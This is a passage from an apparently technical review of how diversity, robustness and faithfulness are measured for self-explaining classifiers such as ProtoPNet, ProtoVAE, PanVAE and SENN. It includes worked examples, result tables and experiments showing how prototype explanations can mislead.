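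In the published results, KMEx scored 0.000 on six datasets and 0.026 on CelebA, while ProtoVAE scored 0.014 on all seven. On MNIST, ProtoVAE's score was close to the best its formula allows, so KMEx's lead is not meaningful. ProtoPNet scored between 0.12 and 0.72, and its difference from ProtoVAE is meaningful because the two use the same formula. FLINT scored between 0.95 and 1.00, but it computes similarity with a linear layer, so the scale of its similarities may explain some of that poor result.

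Gautam and colleagues use each model's own similarity measure because a single distance measure would be unfair to models that compare directions, and a single directional measure would be unfair to the others. They also warn that the score can only serve as an internal check of each model by its own standard. But their radar plot puts all the models on one diversity axis, which encourages readers to compare scores across models.

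The score can also worsen when the pictures look more diverse. Replacing ProtoPNet's prototypes on MNIST with k-means prototypes from the same encoder worsened the score from 0.17 to 0.34, though the researchers judged the new pictures drastically more diverse.

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* applies the same measures to every model, including the average cosine distance between prototypes of the same class and the distance between the places in a photograph where different prototypes match best. It calculates them from the five strongest matches in each image because users see only a few prototypes at a time. These measures are easier to compare across models, although cosine distance still favors models that rely on vector direction.

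### Attributes in CelebA

A more direct test of diversity is whether the prototypes show the different kinds of people or things in a class. Gautam and colleagues ran such a test using CelebA, which has labels for 40 attributes. They trained several models on it, represented each prototype by its nearest training photograph, and counted how many of the attributes those photographs captured.

ProtoPNet captured 32 attributes with 12 prototypes, and adding more prototypes did not raise that number. FLINT captured fewer. The k-means prototypes always captured more attributes as more prototypes were added, even when they came from ProtoPNet's or FLINT's encoder. FLINT improved most with k-means prototypes, which suggests that its encoder had learned distinctions that its own prototypes did not show.

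Gautam and colleagues also checked whether attributes occurred together in the prototypes as often as in the training data. ProtoPNet's prototypes matched these frequencies least closely, while those of ProtoVAE and KMEx came closer as the number of prototypes increased.

This test avoids the problem of similarity functions, but it depends on the nearest photograph, and even a ghost in an empty region has a nearest photograph. Prototypes can also capture common attributes fairly easily by chance. If 5% of faces have some attribute, 40 randomly chosen photographs will include at least one face with that attribute about 87% of the time. A comparison with random photographs would show how much the prototypes add.

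### Covering the data: Pantypes and ProtoGMVAE

Prototypes can carry non-overlapping information, as the 2022 definition of diversity requires, and still represent only a small part of a class. Kjærsgaard and colleagues found that ProtoVAE's prototypes were mostly at right angles to each other but occupied only a small region. Giving the orthonormality term 100 times more weight made little difference.

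The formula may explain why. With two prototypes, subtracting the average leaves two opposite columns, which can't be at right angles. For any number of prototypes, the penalty is smallest when they are √2 (about 1.41) apart. The penalty therefore prevents collapse but also discourages prototypes from spreading further, however varied the class is. This limit would barely affect the entropy score. With ε at 0.0001, 50 prototypes all √2 apart score about 0.018, compared with 0.013 for prototypes infinitely far apart.

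PanVAE, the model in the Pantypes paper, replaces the orthonormality term with one based on volume:

L_vol = (1/K) Σₖ 1 / √det(Gₖ)

Gₖ contains the dot products of class k's prototypes, without subtracting their average. The square root of its determinant is the volume of the slanted box whose edges are the prototypes. For the two prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1), the box is a square of area 1 and the loss is 1. For (3, 0) and (0, 3), the area is 9 and the loss is 0.11. If the prototypes are nearly parallel, the area is close to zero and the loss is very large. Training therefore pushes prototypes apart without setting a distance at which they should stop.

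Kjærsgaard and colleagues tested coverage on the "bag" class of Fashion-MNIST. They took the 100 images nearest to each of five prototypes and drew the smallest convex outline around them on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings. The outline covered 77% of the class's area for PanVAE and 33% for ProtoVAE. The test used only one class, and reducing 256 dimensions to two can distort distances. The Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the spread of the images around each prototype with the distances between prototypes, doesn't depend on this map. Lower values are better, and PanVAE scored lower than ProtoVAE on all four datasets, for example 1.09 against 1.35 on Fashion-MNIST.

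They also trained both models on UTK Face, a set of about 20,000 photographs labeled by sex and race. White men make up 23% of the people pictured and Black women 9%.

| | ProtoVAE | PanVAE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy overall | 95.08% | 95.42% |
| Accuracy for white men | 96.35% | 95.21% |
| Accuracy for Black women | 91.67% | 94.90% |
| Gap in points | 4.69 | 0.32 |

About three-quarters of the reduction in the gap came from better results for Black women, and the rest from worse results for white men. Kjærsgaard and colleagues caution that their method only encourages visual variety. If backgrounds and poses vary more than faces, the prototypes may represent different backgrounds and poses instead of different groups of people. The team used cropped and aligned photographs to reduce this problem.

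Blanchard and colleagues found that ProtoVAE's prototypes crowd into a small region, and that its pictures of sandals look like an average of many sandals. They also criticize PanVAE for pushing some prototypes to the edges of a class, where they represent very few images. The paper on PanVAE recommends removing any prototype that is never the best match for a training image, which is also the definition of a ghost. However, the supplement to *ProtoGMVAE* (2026) reports no significant difference in PanVAE's scores after this pruning.

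ProtoGMVAE models all the training data as a mixture of Gaussian distributions and uses the center of each as a prototype. The encoder estimates the probability that an image belongs to each distribution, and a linear layer turns these probabilities into a class. Because the distributions must fit the data together, they tend to spread out even without a diversity penalty. The prototypes aren't assigned to fixed classes, so the model can use more of them where the data are more varied. On Fashion-MNIST, it used only six of its 100 prototypes for trousers.

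| | ProtoVAE | PanVAE | ProtoGMVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 91.9% | 91.7% | 91.6% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 84.6% | 83.9% | 82.0% |
| Distance from image to prototype, Fashion-MNIST | 0.0076 | 0.0071 | 0.0023 |
| Distance from image to prototype, CIFAR-10 | 0.0042 | 0.0044 | 0.0031 |
| Variance within a class, Fashion-MNIST | 0.0448 | 0.0659 | 0.0791 |
| Variance within a class, CIFAR-10 | 0.0069 | 0.0076 | 0.0110 |

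The distances and variances compare the pixels of decoded prototypes. A small distance means that images have a prototype that looks like them, and a large variance means that the prototypes of a class look different from one another. ProtoGMVAE did best on both but lost some accuracy. However, meaningless prototypes can also raise pixel variance. On SVHN, some of PanVAE's prototypes were pure noise, and they raised its variance to 0.0265, more than four times ProtoGMVAE's. Blanchard and colleagues removed them before reporting a score of 0.0022. Pixel measures also assess the pictures people see, not the embeddings or probabilities the classifier uses.

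### Does diversity belong to trustworthiness?

The best reason to include diversity is that people may read a list of prototypes as separate reasons. If a classifier shows a doctor three nearly identical prototypes, the doctor may count one resemblance as three pieces of evidence. A faithfulness test might not detect this problem, because all three scores did contribute to the prediction. In the UTK Face results, the model with more varied prototypes also made far fewer mistakes on a smaller group, which is a practical reason to include diversity.

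Jia and colleagues also found that diversity can go together with accuracy and faithfulness. When they removed the right-angle constraint from AMP, its accuracy in classifying bird species fell from 88.4% to 85.2%, and its DAUC, a measure of faithfulness, worsened from 3.45 to 4.95. But the constraint changes how the whole network trains, so reduced diversity may not be the only cause of these losses.

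Some classes, however, need only a few prototypes. In the model described in *OPAL* (2026), prototypes mostly focused on meaningful parts of the image when each class had one, three or five. With ten per class, a few focused on uninformative areas or the background, perhaps because the classes had no more distinctive parts. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* treats having few active prototypes as good in itself, because shorter explanations are easier to follow.

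Diversity can also conflict with faithfulness. If a classifier detects COVID-19 only from the lettering on X-rays, its prototypes should all show lettering. Requiring varied prototypes could add pictures of lungs, which would make the classifier look more sensible than it is.

This makes diversity a poor condition for trustworthiness, although users still need to know when several prototypes give essentially the same reason. Reporting diversity separately also lets users decide how much it matters. On CIFAR-10, for example, they could choose ProtoVAE for its extra 2.6 points of accuracy or ProtoGMVAE for its more representative prototypes.

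## How is the faithfulness of an explanation measured?

Nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful from the explanation alone, so researchers have to compare it with something else. Papers on self-explaining classifiers make three kinds of comparison and often mix them up:

| Property | Question | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the model itself | Do the features that the explanation marks as important really affect this model's output? | Remove the features and see how much the output changes |
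| Agreement with the black box | Does the classifier give the same explanations as its black-box counterpart? | Distance between the two models' relevance maps |
| Robustness | Do similar inputs get similar explanations? | Change in the explanation, relative to the change in the input |

A classifier can do well on one of these and badly on the others. For example, a program that gave the same explanation for every photograph would be perfectly robust, but its explanations would be useless.

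### Robustness: comparing similar inputs

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure the stability of SENN's explanations by looking for the worst case. They start from an input x and search the inputs x′ close to it for the one that makes this ratio as large as possible:

‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

The ratio divides the change in SENN's coefficients by the change in its concepts. Suppose a nearby input changes the concepts by 0.1. If the coefficients change by 0.05, the ratio is 0.5 and the explanation is fairly stable. If they change by 2, the ratio is 20, and two nearly identical inputs have very different explanations. For post-hoc methods such as LIME, the method's relevance scores replace the coefficients and the raw input replaces the concepts.

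SENN was consistently more stable than the post-hoc methods in these tests. The search for the worst cases was more thorough for SENN, because its structure makes an efficient search possible. For the post-hoc methods, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola limited the search to 40 tries for LIME and 200 for each of the others. A less thorough search tends to miss the worst cases, so the post-hoc methods may be even less stable than they appeared.

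Increasing stability can reduce accuracy. On MNIST, SENN scored 99.11% with no stability penalty and 98.7% with the strongest penalty tested. There was also a trade-off on two other datasets, although adding the penalty often improved accuracy.

A faithful explanation has to change when the model's behavior does, so an unstable explanation isn't always a bad one. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object that the usual measures of stability largely don't account for whether the model's output changed. They propose a new definition of similar inputs, so that the score reflects weaknesses in the explanation method and not in the network.

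### Faithfulness: removing features

Researchers usually test faithfulness to the model itself by removing some features from the input and observing the output. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola remove features one at a time, record how far the probability of the predicted class drops, and calculate the correlation between these drops and the relevance scores. If three features have relevance scores of 3, 2 and 1, and removing them lowers the probability by 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the correlation is 1. If the drops are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, the correlation is −1, because the explanation ranks the features in the reverse order of their effect.

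Removing a feature from most networks is hard. An image network needs a value for every pixel, so researchers "remove" a pixel by painting it black or giving it an average color. In SENN, they can remove a concept by setting its coefficient to zero. In the earlier digit example, a diagonal stroke contributed 2.7 to the score for "7" and a closed loop contributed −0.2, for a total of 2.5. Without the stroke the score is −0.2, and without the loop it is 2.7.

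Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that this makes the test more reliable for SENN. This also makes the test easier to pass, since SENN's score is a sum and removing a term must change it by exactly that term. The test doesn't show how SENN would score a real image that had no diagonal stroke, because SENN would compute new coefficients for that image.

Another common check, which has a similar weakness, is whether the relevance scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for some baseline, such as a blank image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that some methods guarantee this sum and so pass trivially. The scores can also be individually wrong but have the right total. If one feature contributed 2 and another contributed nothing, an explanation that swapped their scores would still add up to 2.

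### Average drop and average increase

In the ProtoVAE paper, Gautam and colleagues tested whether the pixels that a relevance map marks as unimportant really are unimportant. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a test image and a prototype, and record their similarity score.
2. Draw the relevance map for that prototype.
3. Mask the half of the pixels that the map marks as least relevant. In grayscale datasets the masked pixels become black, and in color datasets they get random values.
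4. Record the new similarity score.
5. Repeat this for every prototype and many images.

The average drop is the average percentage by which the score falls, counting any rise as zero. The average increase is the share of cases in which the score rises. A good map should have a low average drop, because removing irrelevant pixels should lower the score very little. It should also have a high average increase, because removing those pixels may eliminate distractions and raise the score.

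Suppose one prototype's score falls 5%, from 2.40 to 2.28, and another's rises from 0.22 to 0.25. The average drop is (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5%, and the average increase is 1/2 = 0.5.

ProtoVAE did better than ProtoPNet on most of these tests. On CIFAR-10, its average drop was 6.6% and ProtoPNet's was 11.6%, and its average increase was 0.7 compared with ProtoPNet's 0.5. On MNIST, the average drop was 0.4% for ProtoVAE and 3.4% for ProtoPNet.

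These numbers need care because they describe similarity to prototypes, not the final prediction, and give every prototype equal weight. On CIFAR-10, 90 of the 100 prototypes belong to classes other than the image's own, so most of the average concerns prototypes that may have had little effect on the decision. On MNIST, most of each image is already black, so a map that ranks the background as least relevant can get an average drop near zero because painting black pixels black changes nothing.

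### Relevance ordering and a reversed result

The relevance ordering test does measure effects on the final prediction. In the 2022 version, Gautam and colleagues started with a random image and gradually added the real image's pixels, beginning with those the relevance map ranked highest, and recorded the probability of the predicted class at each stage. If the map ranks the right pixels highest, the probability rises early and the area under the probability curve is large. For comparison, they also added the pixels in random order.

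ProtoVAE beat ProtoPNet on all three datasets that Gautam and colleagues tested: MNIST, QuickDraw and SVHN. On MNIST, ProtoPNet's maps did worse than a random ordering, which the researchers took as evidence that its explanations were not trustworthy.

Two years later, the KMEx paper reported nearly the opposite. Gautam and colleagues began with the real image this time and replaced its least relevant pixels with noise, a few at a time. If the map is good, the probability stays high for longer. These are the areas under the curve for four of the seven datasets, where higher is better:

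| Dataset | Black box | KMEx | ProtoPNet | ProtoVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.397 | 0.401 | 0.572 | 0.200 |
| STL-10 | 0.466 | 0.454 | 0.445 | 0.113 |
| QuickDraw | 0.688 | 0.686 | 0.667 | 0.129 |
| CelebA | 0.671 | 0.616 | 0.698 | 0.832 |

On MNIST, ProtoPNet now had the best score of these four and ProtoVAE had the worst. ProtoVAE's curve stayed below the curve for its own random ordering. The order on QuickDraw was also reversed.

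As in the accuracy comparisons, ProtoPNet had a larger encoder in the second paper, while ProtoVAE kept its small one on MNIST. The larger encoder may explain why ProtoPNet improved on MNIST, but it can't explain why ProtoVAE got worse.

The procedure also changed, though less than it seems. Halfway through either version, the classifier receives an image in which the more relevant half of the pixels are real and the rest are random. If both versions use the same kind of noise, one curve is the other in reverse. The difference in how the relevance maps are drawn may matter more. Both papers trace relevance from a prototype back through ProtoVAE's encoder to the pixels, but they use different rules for passing it from layer to layer. The KMEx paper also uses this tracing for ProtoPNet, whose maps the ProtoVAE paper had described as extremely coarse.

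Neither paper tests these changes one at a time, so we don't know which one reversed the result. But if drawing the map differently can turn a good score into a bad one, the test measures the drawing method as well as the classifier. This matters for these models because they don't use the maps to compute their predictions.

The areas are also hard to compare between models. A classifier whose probabilities stay high under noise will get a large area with almost any map, so the gap between a model's curve and its own random curve is more informative than the area alone. Areas are hard to compare between datasets too, because a pure guess gives a probability of about 0.5 on CelebA, which has two classes, and 0.1 on the others, which have ten.

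The KMEx paper calls this test "robustness", but the test does not compare the explanations of similar inputs, so a classifier could score high and still give completely different explanations for two nearly identical photographs.

### Agreement with the black box

To measure agreement with the black box, which the KMEx paper calls faithfulness, Gautam and colleagues draw a relevance map for each model's prediction and rescale each map so that its values are positive and add up to 1. They then calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

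divergence = Σ p log(p / q)

Here p is a pixel's share of the relevance in the self-explaining classifier's map, q is its share in the black box's map, and the sum is over all pixels. For an image with only two pixels, if the classifier's map gives them shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and the black box's map gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4, or about 0.19.

A low divergence need not mean that the explanations are faithful to the classifier itself. On MNIST, for example, KMEx had a lower divergence than ProtoPNet (0.130 versus 0.749), but its maps also scored lower in the relevance ordering test (0.401 versus 0.572). The black box's maps scored 0.397, almost the same as KMEx's.

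The rescaling also drops minus signs, so the maps no longer distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. If a bird's beak counts toward "sparrow" in one model and against it in the other, the two maps can still be identical.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Researchers who work with text often use two measures from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets for models that select a few words of a text as their rationale.

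- Sufficiency is the original probability of the predicted class minus its probability when the model sees only the rationale. A low value is better, because it means that the rationale was enough to support the prediction.
- Comprehensiveness is the original probability minus the probability when the model sees everything except the rationale. A high value is better, because it means that the prediction depended on the rationale.

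Suppose a classifier assigns the film review "superb photography, and never boring" a 0.90 probability of being "positive". Rationale A is "superb photography" and rationale B is "never".

| | Rationale A | Rationale B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability from the rationale alone | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Probability without the rationale | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.10 | 0.70 |

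A scores higher on sufficiency, and B scores higher on comprehensiveness. "Superb photography" is enough to support the prediction by itself, but removing it changes little because "never boring" is also praise. "Never" means little by itself, but removing it turns "never boring" into "boring". It would be odd to call either rationale simply more faithful, since A shows what was enough for the prediction and B shows what the prediction needed.

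The same disagreement occurs with real classifiers. Some explanation methods give every word a score instead of selecting a rationale. For these, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in turn and average the results. They tried several methods on one classifier of film reviews:

| Method | Agreement with words that people marked | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
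|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention uses the weights that the network places on the words, and gradients measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word. Attention scored better than gradients on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness. On a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention did slightly better than random scores on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081) but worse on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487, where lower is better).

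Attention also agreed best with the words that people had marked as evidence, while LIME did best on both tests of faithfulness. An explanation can therefore look sensible to people without being the best guide to what the model used. Since all four rows describe the same classifier, no one could have used its accuracy to decide which explanation to believe.

DeYoung and colleagues presented these as simple first measures and called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

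### Why the measures disagree

If two measures disagree about a model's explanations, one might be more accurate than the other, as with two thermometers. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that this is usually the wrong way to see it. They reconstruct eight existing measures from three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favor, and how to combine the results. Tests such as average drop, which are not among the eight, fit the same scheme:

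| Measure | Altered inputs | Favorable response | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Input without the important features | The score falls | One difference, or an average over several lengths |
| Sufficiency | Important features only | The score stays high | One difference, or an average over several lengths |
| Infidelity | Many small changes to the input | The score changes by the amount that the explanation predicts | Average squared error |
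| Faithfulness correlation | Input without random groups of features | Groups with more relevance cause bigger drops | Correlation |
| Average drop | Image without its least relevant half | The similarity does not fall | Average, with rises counted as zero |
| Average increase | Image without its least relevant half | The similarity rises | Share of cases |

Average drop and average increase can disagree even though they use the same altered images. If every score falls by 1% with one set of maps, its average drop is 1% and its average increase is 0. If half the scores rise and the other half fall by 20% with another set, its average drop is 10% and its average increase is 0.5. The first set does better on average drop, but the second does better on average increase.

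Measured faithfulness also depends on how the results are combined. Multiplying all of an explanation's relevance scores by ten leaves a correlation unchanged but can greatly increase its infidelity, because the predicted changes become ten times as large.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from either of the others. Their example is a model with four features and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on which feature it is. Three explanations assign different relevance scores to the features:

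| Relevance scores | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation ranks first on one measure. The explanation in the top row perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but ranks last on the other two measures. This is possible because the features interact. Features 1 and 2 have the largest effects when removed individually, but they give a score of only 1 when the other two features are missing. The model isn't especially strange, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

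Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. It requires an explanation to be accurate about the model, but a list of important features doesn't specify in what sense they are important. The appropriate test depends on whether the list means that the features were enough to produce the output, that the model needed them, or that changing each one would alter the output by a certain amount.

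Their scheme covers tests of how a fixed model responds to altered inputs. It therefore leaves out formal guarantees of faithfulness, as well as simulatability gain, which measures how much an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers.

### Choosing a measure for a purpose

Shanklin and colleagues think the intended use of an explanation should determine how it is tested. Their main example is the notice American lenders must send to state the principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile, dividing the difference in their scores among factors such as credit history, and naming the factors with the largest shares.

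Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method splits the 4 points equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice that lists the two largest reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender's record of credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

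Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone also fails in some cases. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors are ranked as having no effect. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't claim to have found the right rule, but they say that a lender who uses the splitting method has to explain why it suits a notice that should help applicants find errors and improve their applications.

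The reference profile also needs a justification. In their illustration, the Wells Fargo researchers used a favorable profile at the 75th percentile of each factor. Shanklin and colleagues prefer an applicant who only just qualified, because the notice should show where the application fell short of approval.

The same reasoning applies to self-explaining classifiers. A developer who suspects that an X-ray classifier relies on lettering needs to know whether the diagnosis changes without the lettering, which comprehensiveness measures. A doctor may want to know whether the region in the explanation would support the diagnosis by itself, which is sufficiency. Many users would want both measures.

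A developer could abuse this freedom by calculating several measures, publishing the most flattering one and then thinking of a use that justifies it. Choosing the measure and stating the reason before running the test would make this harder.

### The problem of unnatural inputs

Nearly all these tests show the model something it never saw in training, such as a photograph with parts blacked out or a sentence with words removed. Its output may change because the input looks strange, even if the missing part was unimportant.

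Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give an example from brain scans. A network correctly labeled a scan "tumor" and gave the same answer when shown only some of the relevant parts. But when they masked irrelevant parts, it switched to "healthy", although the tumor was still visible. A removal test would wrongly rate the irrelevant parts as important evidence of a tumor, because the network behaves this way only on images with black patches, which it would not be given in a hospital.

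Random orderings don't fully solve this. A coarse relevance map keeps solid blocks of the picture, while a random ordering leaves scattered pixels, so the resulting images are unnatural in different ways.

One solution is to make the altered inputs more natural. Researchers can fill a gap with realistic content from a second model, or average the results over many plausible fillings, but these methods are complicated and can introduce their own errors. For text, *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) uses softer versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness that remove part of each word's embedding. For a word with an importance of 0.8, the sufficiency test keeps each number in the embedding with a probability of 80%, and the comprehensiveness test keeps each with a probability of 20%. Some of every word stays in the input, although a partly erased embedding may also be unfamiliar to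 the model.

Another solution is to retrain the model. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". ROAR removes the supposedly important pixels from the images, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how far accuracy falls. Because the new model was trained on images with gaps, a fall in accuracy means that the removed pixels held useful information.

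But ROAR measures retrained models rather than the original one, as *GANMEX* (2020) points out, so it mostly shows whether the explanation found the key features of the dataset. Suppose two features carry the same information and the original model used only one of them. A faithful explanation would identify that feature, but once it was removed, the new model would learn to use the other. Accuracy would not fall, and the faithful explanation would look wrong. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, since its developers trained five models for each method and each level of removal. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that its scores also have a persistent bias related to how blurry the relevance maps are.

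Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction called MCal that takes less computation. It leaves the network unchanged and adds a small linear layer to adjust the network's outputs on masked inputs. For a problem with two classes, the layer has only six parameters. On brain scans, MCal improved the sufficiency of explanations from LIME and SHAP, and it often worked as well as retraining or redesigning the network.

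However, MCal may correct too much. It trains the layer to give each masked input the same answer that the network gave for the full input. This is right when the mask covers something irrelevant, but the answer should change when the mask covers the tumor. The layer is too simple to restore a hidden tumor in a particular scan, but it could still make the network seem to rely on the tumor less than it does. The explanations also describe the network together with its correction, which is not quite the model that the hospital uses.

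Training the model on masked inputs before anyone uses it avoids that mismatch. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) trained the language model RoBERTa this way. RoBERTa's accuracy did not fall on any of 16 datasets, and a statistical test confirmed that masked text was no longer unusual for the model. *F-Fidelity* (2024) instead uses fine-tuning during the evaluation, and found that this made its scores more reliable than those of earlier methods.

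Self-explaining classifiers seem well suited to training on masked inputs, because their designers already train them to give explanations. The designers could include masked images in that training and then run the removal tests on the same model people will use. Masked images would then be familiar to the model, but the designers would still have to choose between sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

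## Are prototype explanations faithful because the classifier uses them?

Tests of faithfulness can seem unnecessary for a prototype classifier such as ProtoPNet, because the similarity scores in its explanation are the ones it adds up to choose a class. A post-hoc method can misdescribe a network because it is separate from the computation that produces the prediction, but on this view ProtoPNet's explanation is faithful by construction.

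The argument holds for the full list of scores and weights. But users see only a few of ProtoPNet's 2,000 bird prototypes, each next to a picture of the region that supposedly matched. The picture may not show what produced the score, since the encoder is opaque. The displayed scores may also not be enough to determine the class.

### What the network finds similar

"This head looks like that head" is informative only if the network's measure of similarity roughly matches the user's. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether the two match with two experiments on ProtoPNets trained to recognize birds.

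In the first experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues took a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as a head prototype that matched the bird's head. They then changed some pixels by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255 to weaken that match and create a stronger one elsewhere. The photograph looked the same to people, and the network still classified the species correctly, but the head prototype now matched the bird's stomach. They tried to move the five strongest prototypes in each of 200 photographs, and succeeded with at least one of the five in 99.5% of the photographs when the encoder was ResNet-18 and in 93% when it was ResNet-34.

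Training the networks on deliberately altered images reduced these rates to 34% and 27%, but it also reduced accuracy by about 20 points, from 75.8% to 56.3% for ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for ResNet-34.

A defender of prototypes could reply that ordinary photographs don't contain such carefully designed noise. The scores also remained correct in one sense, since the embedding of the stomach was close to the prototype, but closeness in the embedding space didn't mean that the two looked alike.

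The second experiment used a more ordinary kind of noise. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 species at random and compressed their training photographs with JPEG at 20% quality, which leaves marks that people barely notice. Something similar could happen by accident in a dataset drawn from several sources. The ResNet-18 classifier was right 80.2% of the time when the test photographs of the same 100 species were compressed, but only 44.8% of the time when none were. The photographs of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so accuracy on the compressed species must have fallen by about 70 points to account for the whole loss.

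The network had evidently learned to use the compression marks, but its explanations showed heads and wings. Similarity scores dropped sharply without the marks, although the patches looked the same. Compressing random photographs of every species during training made the scores much steadier but did not completely solve the problem. Accuracy rose to 76.3% on the original photographs but fell to 74.7% on the test set with the original pattern of compression. A developer who compared accuracy only on that test set would have preferred the classifier with the misleading explanations.

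### Pixels outside the box

ProtoPNet stretches its grid of scores over the photograph and draws a box around the highest values to mark the matching region. This assumes that each cell describes only the part of the photograph beneath it. But every layer of the encoder mixes information from neighboring positions, so a cell can depend on a much larger area, called its receptive field, and sometimes on the whole photograph.

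Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much the pixels outside the box can affect a prototype's score. For each bird photograph in the test set, they found the prototype with the highest score and drew its box. An algorithm then altered only the pixels outside the box, within a fixed limit, to lower that score as much as possible. If the box contained everything the prototype responded to, the score would not change.

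They tested ProtoPNet, TesNet, ProtoPool (which shares prototypes among classes) and ProtoTree (which arranges prototypes in a decision tree). To try to fix the problem, they also trained versions with random rectangles in half of the training photographs covered with gray or noise. For every model except TesNet, training the best version also included a second pass through the network with everything outside the highlighted region hidden, and a penalty if this changed the prototype's scores.

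| Model | Shift of the box | Fall in score | Accuracy before alteration | Accuracy after alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet, repaired | 8.5% | 1.7% | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| TesNet, repaired | 9.0% | 0.1% | 82.6% | 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoPool, repaired | 30.0% | 8.4% | 81.2% | 77.4% |
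| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| ProtoTree, repaired | 20.7% | 1.7% | 82.9% | 78.0% |

The shift is 0% if the old and new boxes coincide and 100% if they don't overlap. ProtoPNet's best-match score fell by nearly a quarter on average, although nothing inside the box had changed. ProtoTree was the most accurate of the four original models, but it lost the most accuracy when the surroundings changed.

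The repair worked well for ProtoPNet and hardly at all for ProtoPool. Accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed the same or rose slightly, so a developer could not have used it to tell which version had the more reliable boxes. The second pass increased training time by about 40%. Sacha and colleagues picked the best of several versions of each model using the same test, which probably makes the gains look a little larger than they are. The test also measures how much the surroundings can affect a match in the worst case, and their effect in a typical photograph may be smaller.

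### Tracing a score back to the pixels

Another remedy is to leave the classifier alone and draw a better map. Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, introduced prototypical relevance propagation, or PRP, which follows a similarity score backward through the network:

1. Assign the prototype's whole score to the cell that matched best.
2. Divide it among the numbers in that cell's embedding, giving more to those that are closest to the prototype's.
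3. Pass each share back through the encoder, layer by layer, in proportion to what each unit contributed, until it reaches the pixels.

In the second step, each number's share of the score is proportional to one divided by its squared difference from the corresponding number in the prototype. If an embedding has two numbers, with squared differences of 0.1 and 0.4, their weights are 10 and 2.5, so the first receives 80% of the score and the second 20%.

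One test used photographs of horses, some with a photographer's watermark in the corner. ProtoPNet's own map for one horse prototype highlighted the whole corner, so a viewer couldn't tell whether the grass or the watermark had mattered, whereas the PRP map singled out the watermark.

A controlled experiment by Gautam and colleagues showed that vague prototype maps can hide a feature the classifier relies on. They put a yellow square on every stop sign in the training photographs. The resulting ProtoPNet recognized all the stop signs with squares in the test set but only 6.5% of those without. None of its maps for the ten stop-sign prototypes clearly showed the square, though two seemed to include part of it. Removing those two reduced accuracy on signs with squares to 21.6%. But the other eight prototypes had also learned the square, so when the researchers retrained the last layer's weights,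 accuracy on those signs returned to 88.8%, while accuracy on clean signs stayed at 38.2%.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to correct a classifier by deleting bad prototypes. In the earlier experiment with colored squares on bird photographs, people chose which prototypes to remove by looking at each prototype's picture. They could have missed a prototype that responded to a square if its picture seemed to show a wing.

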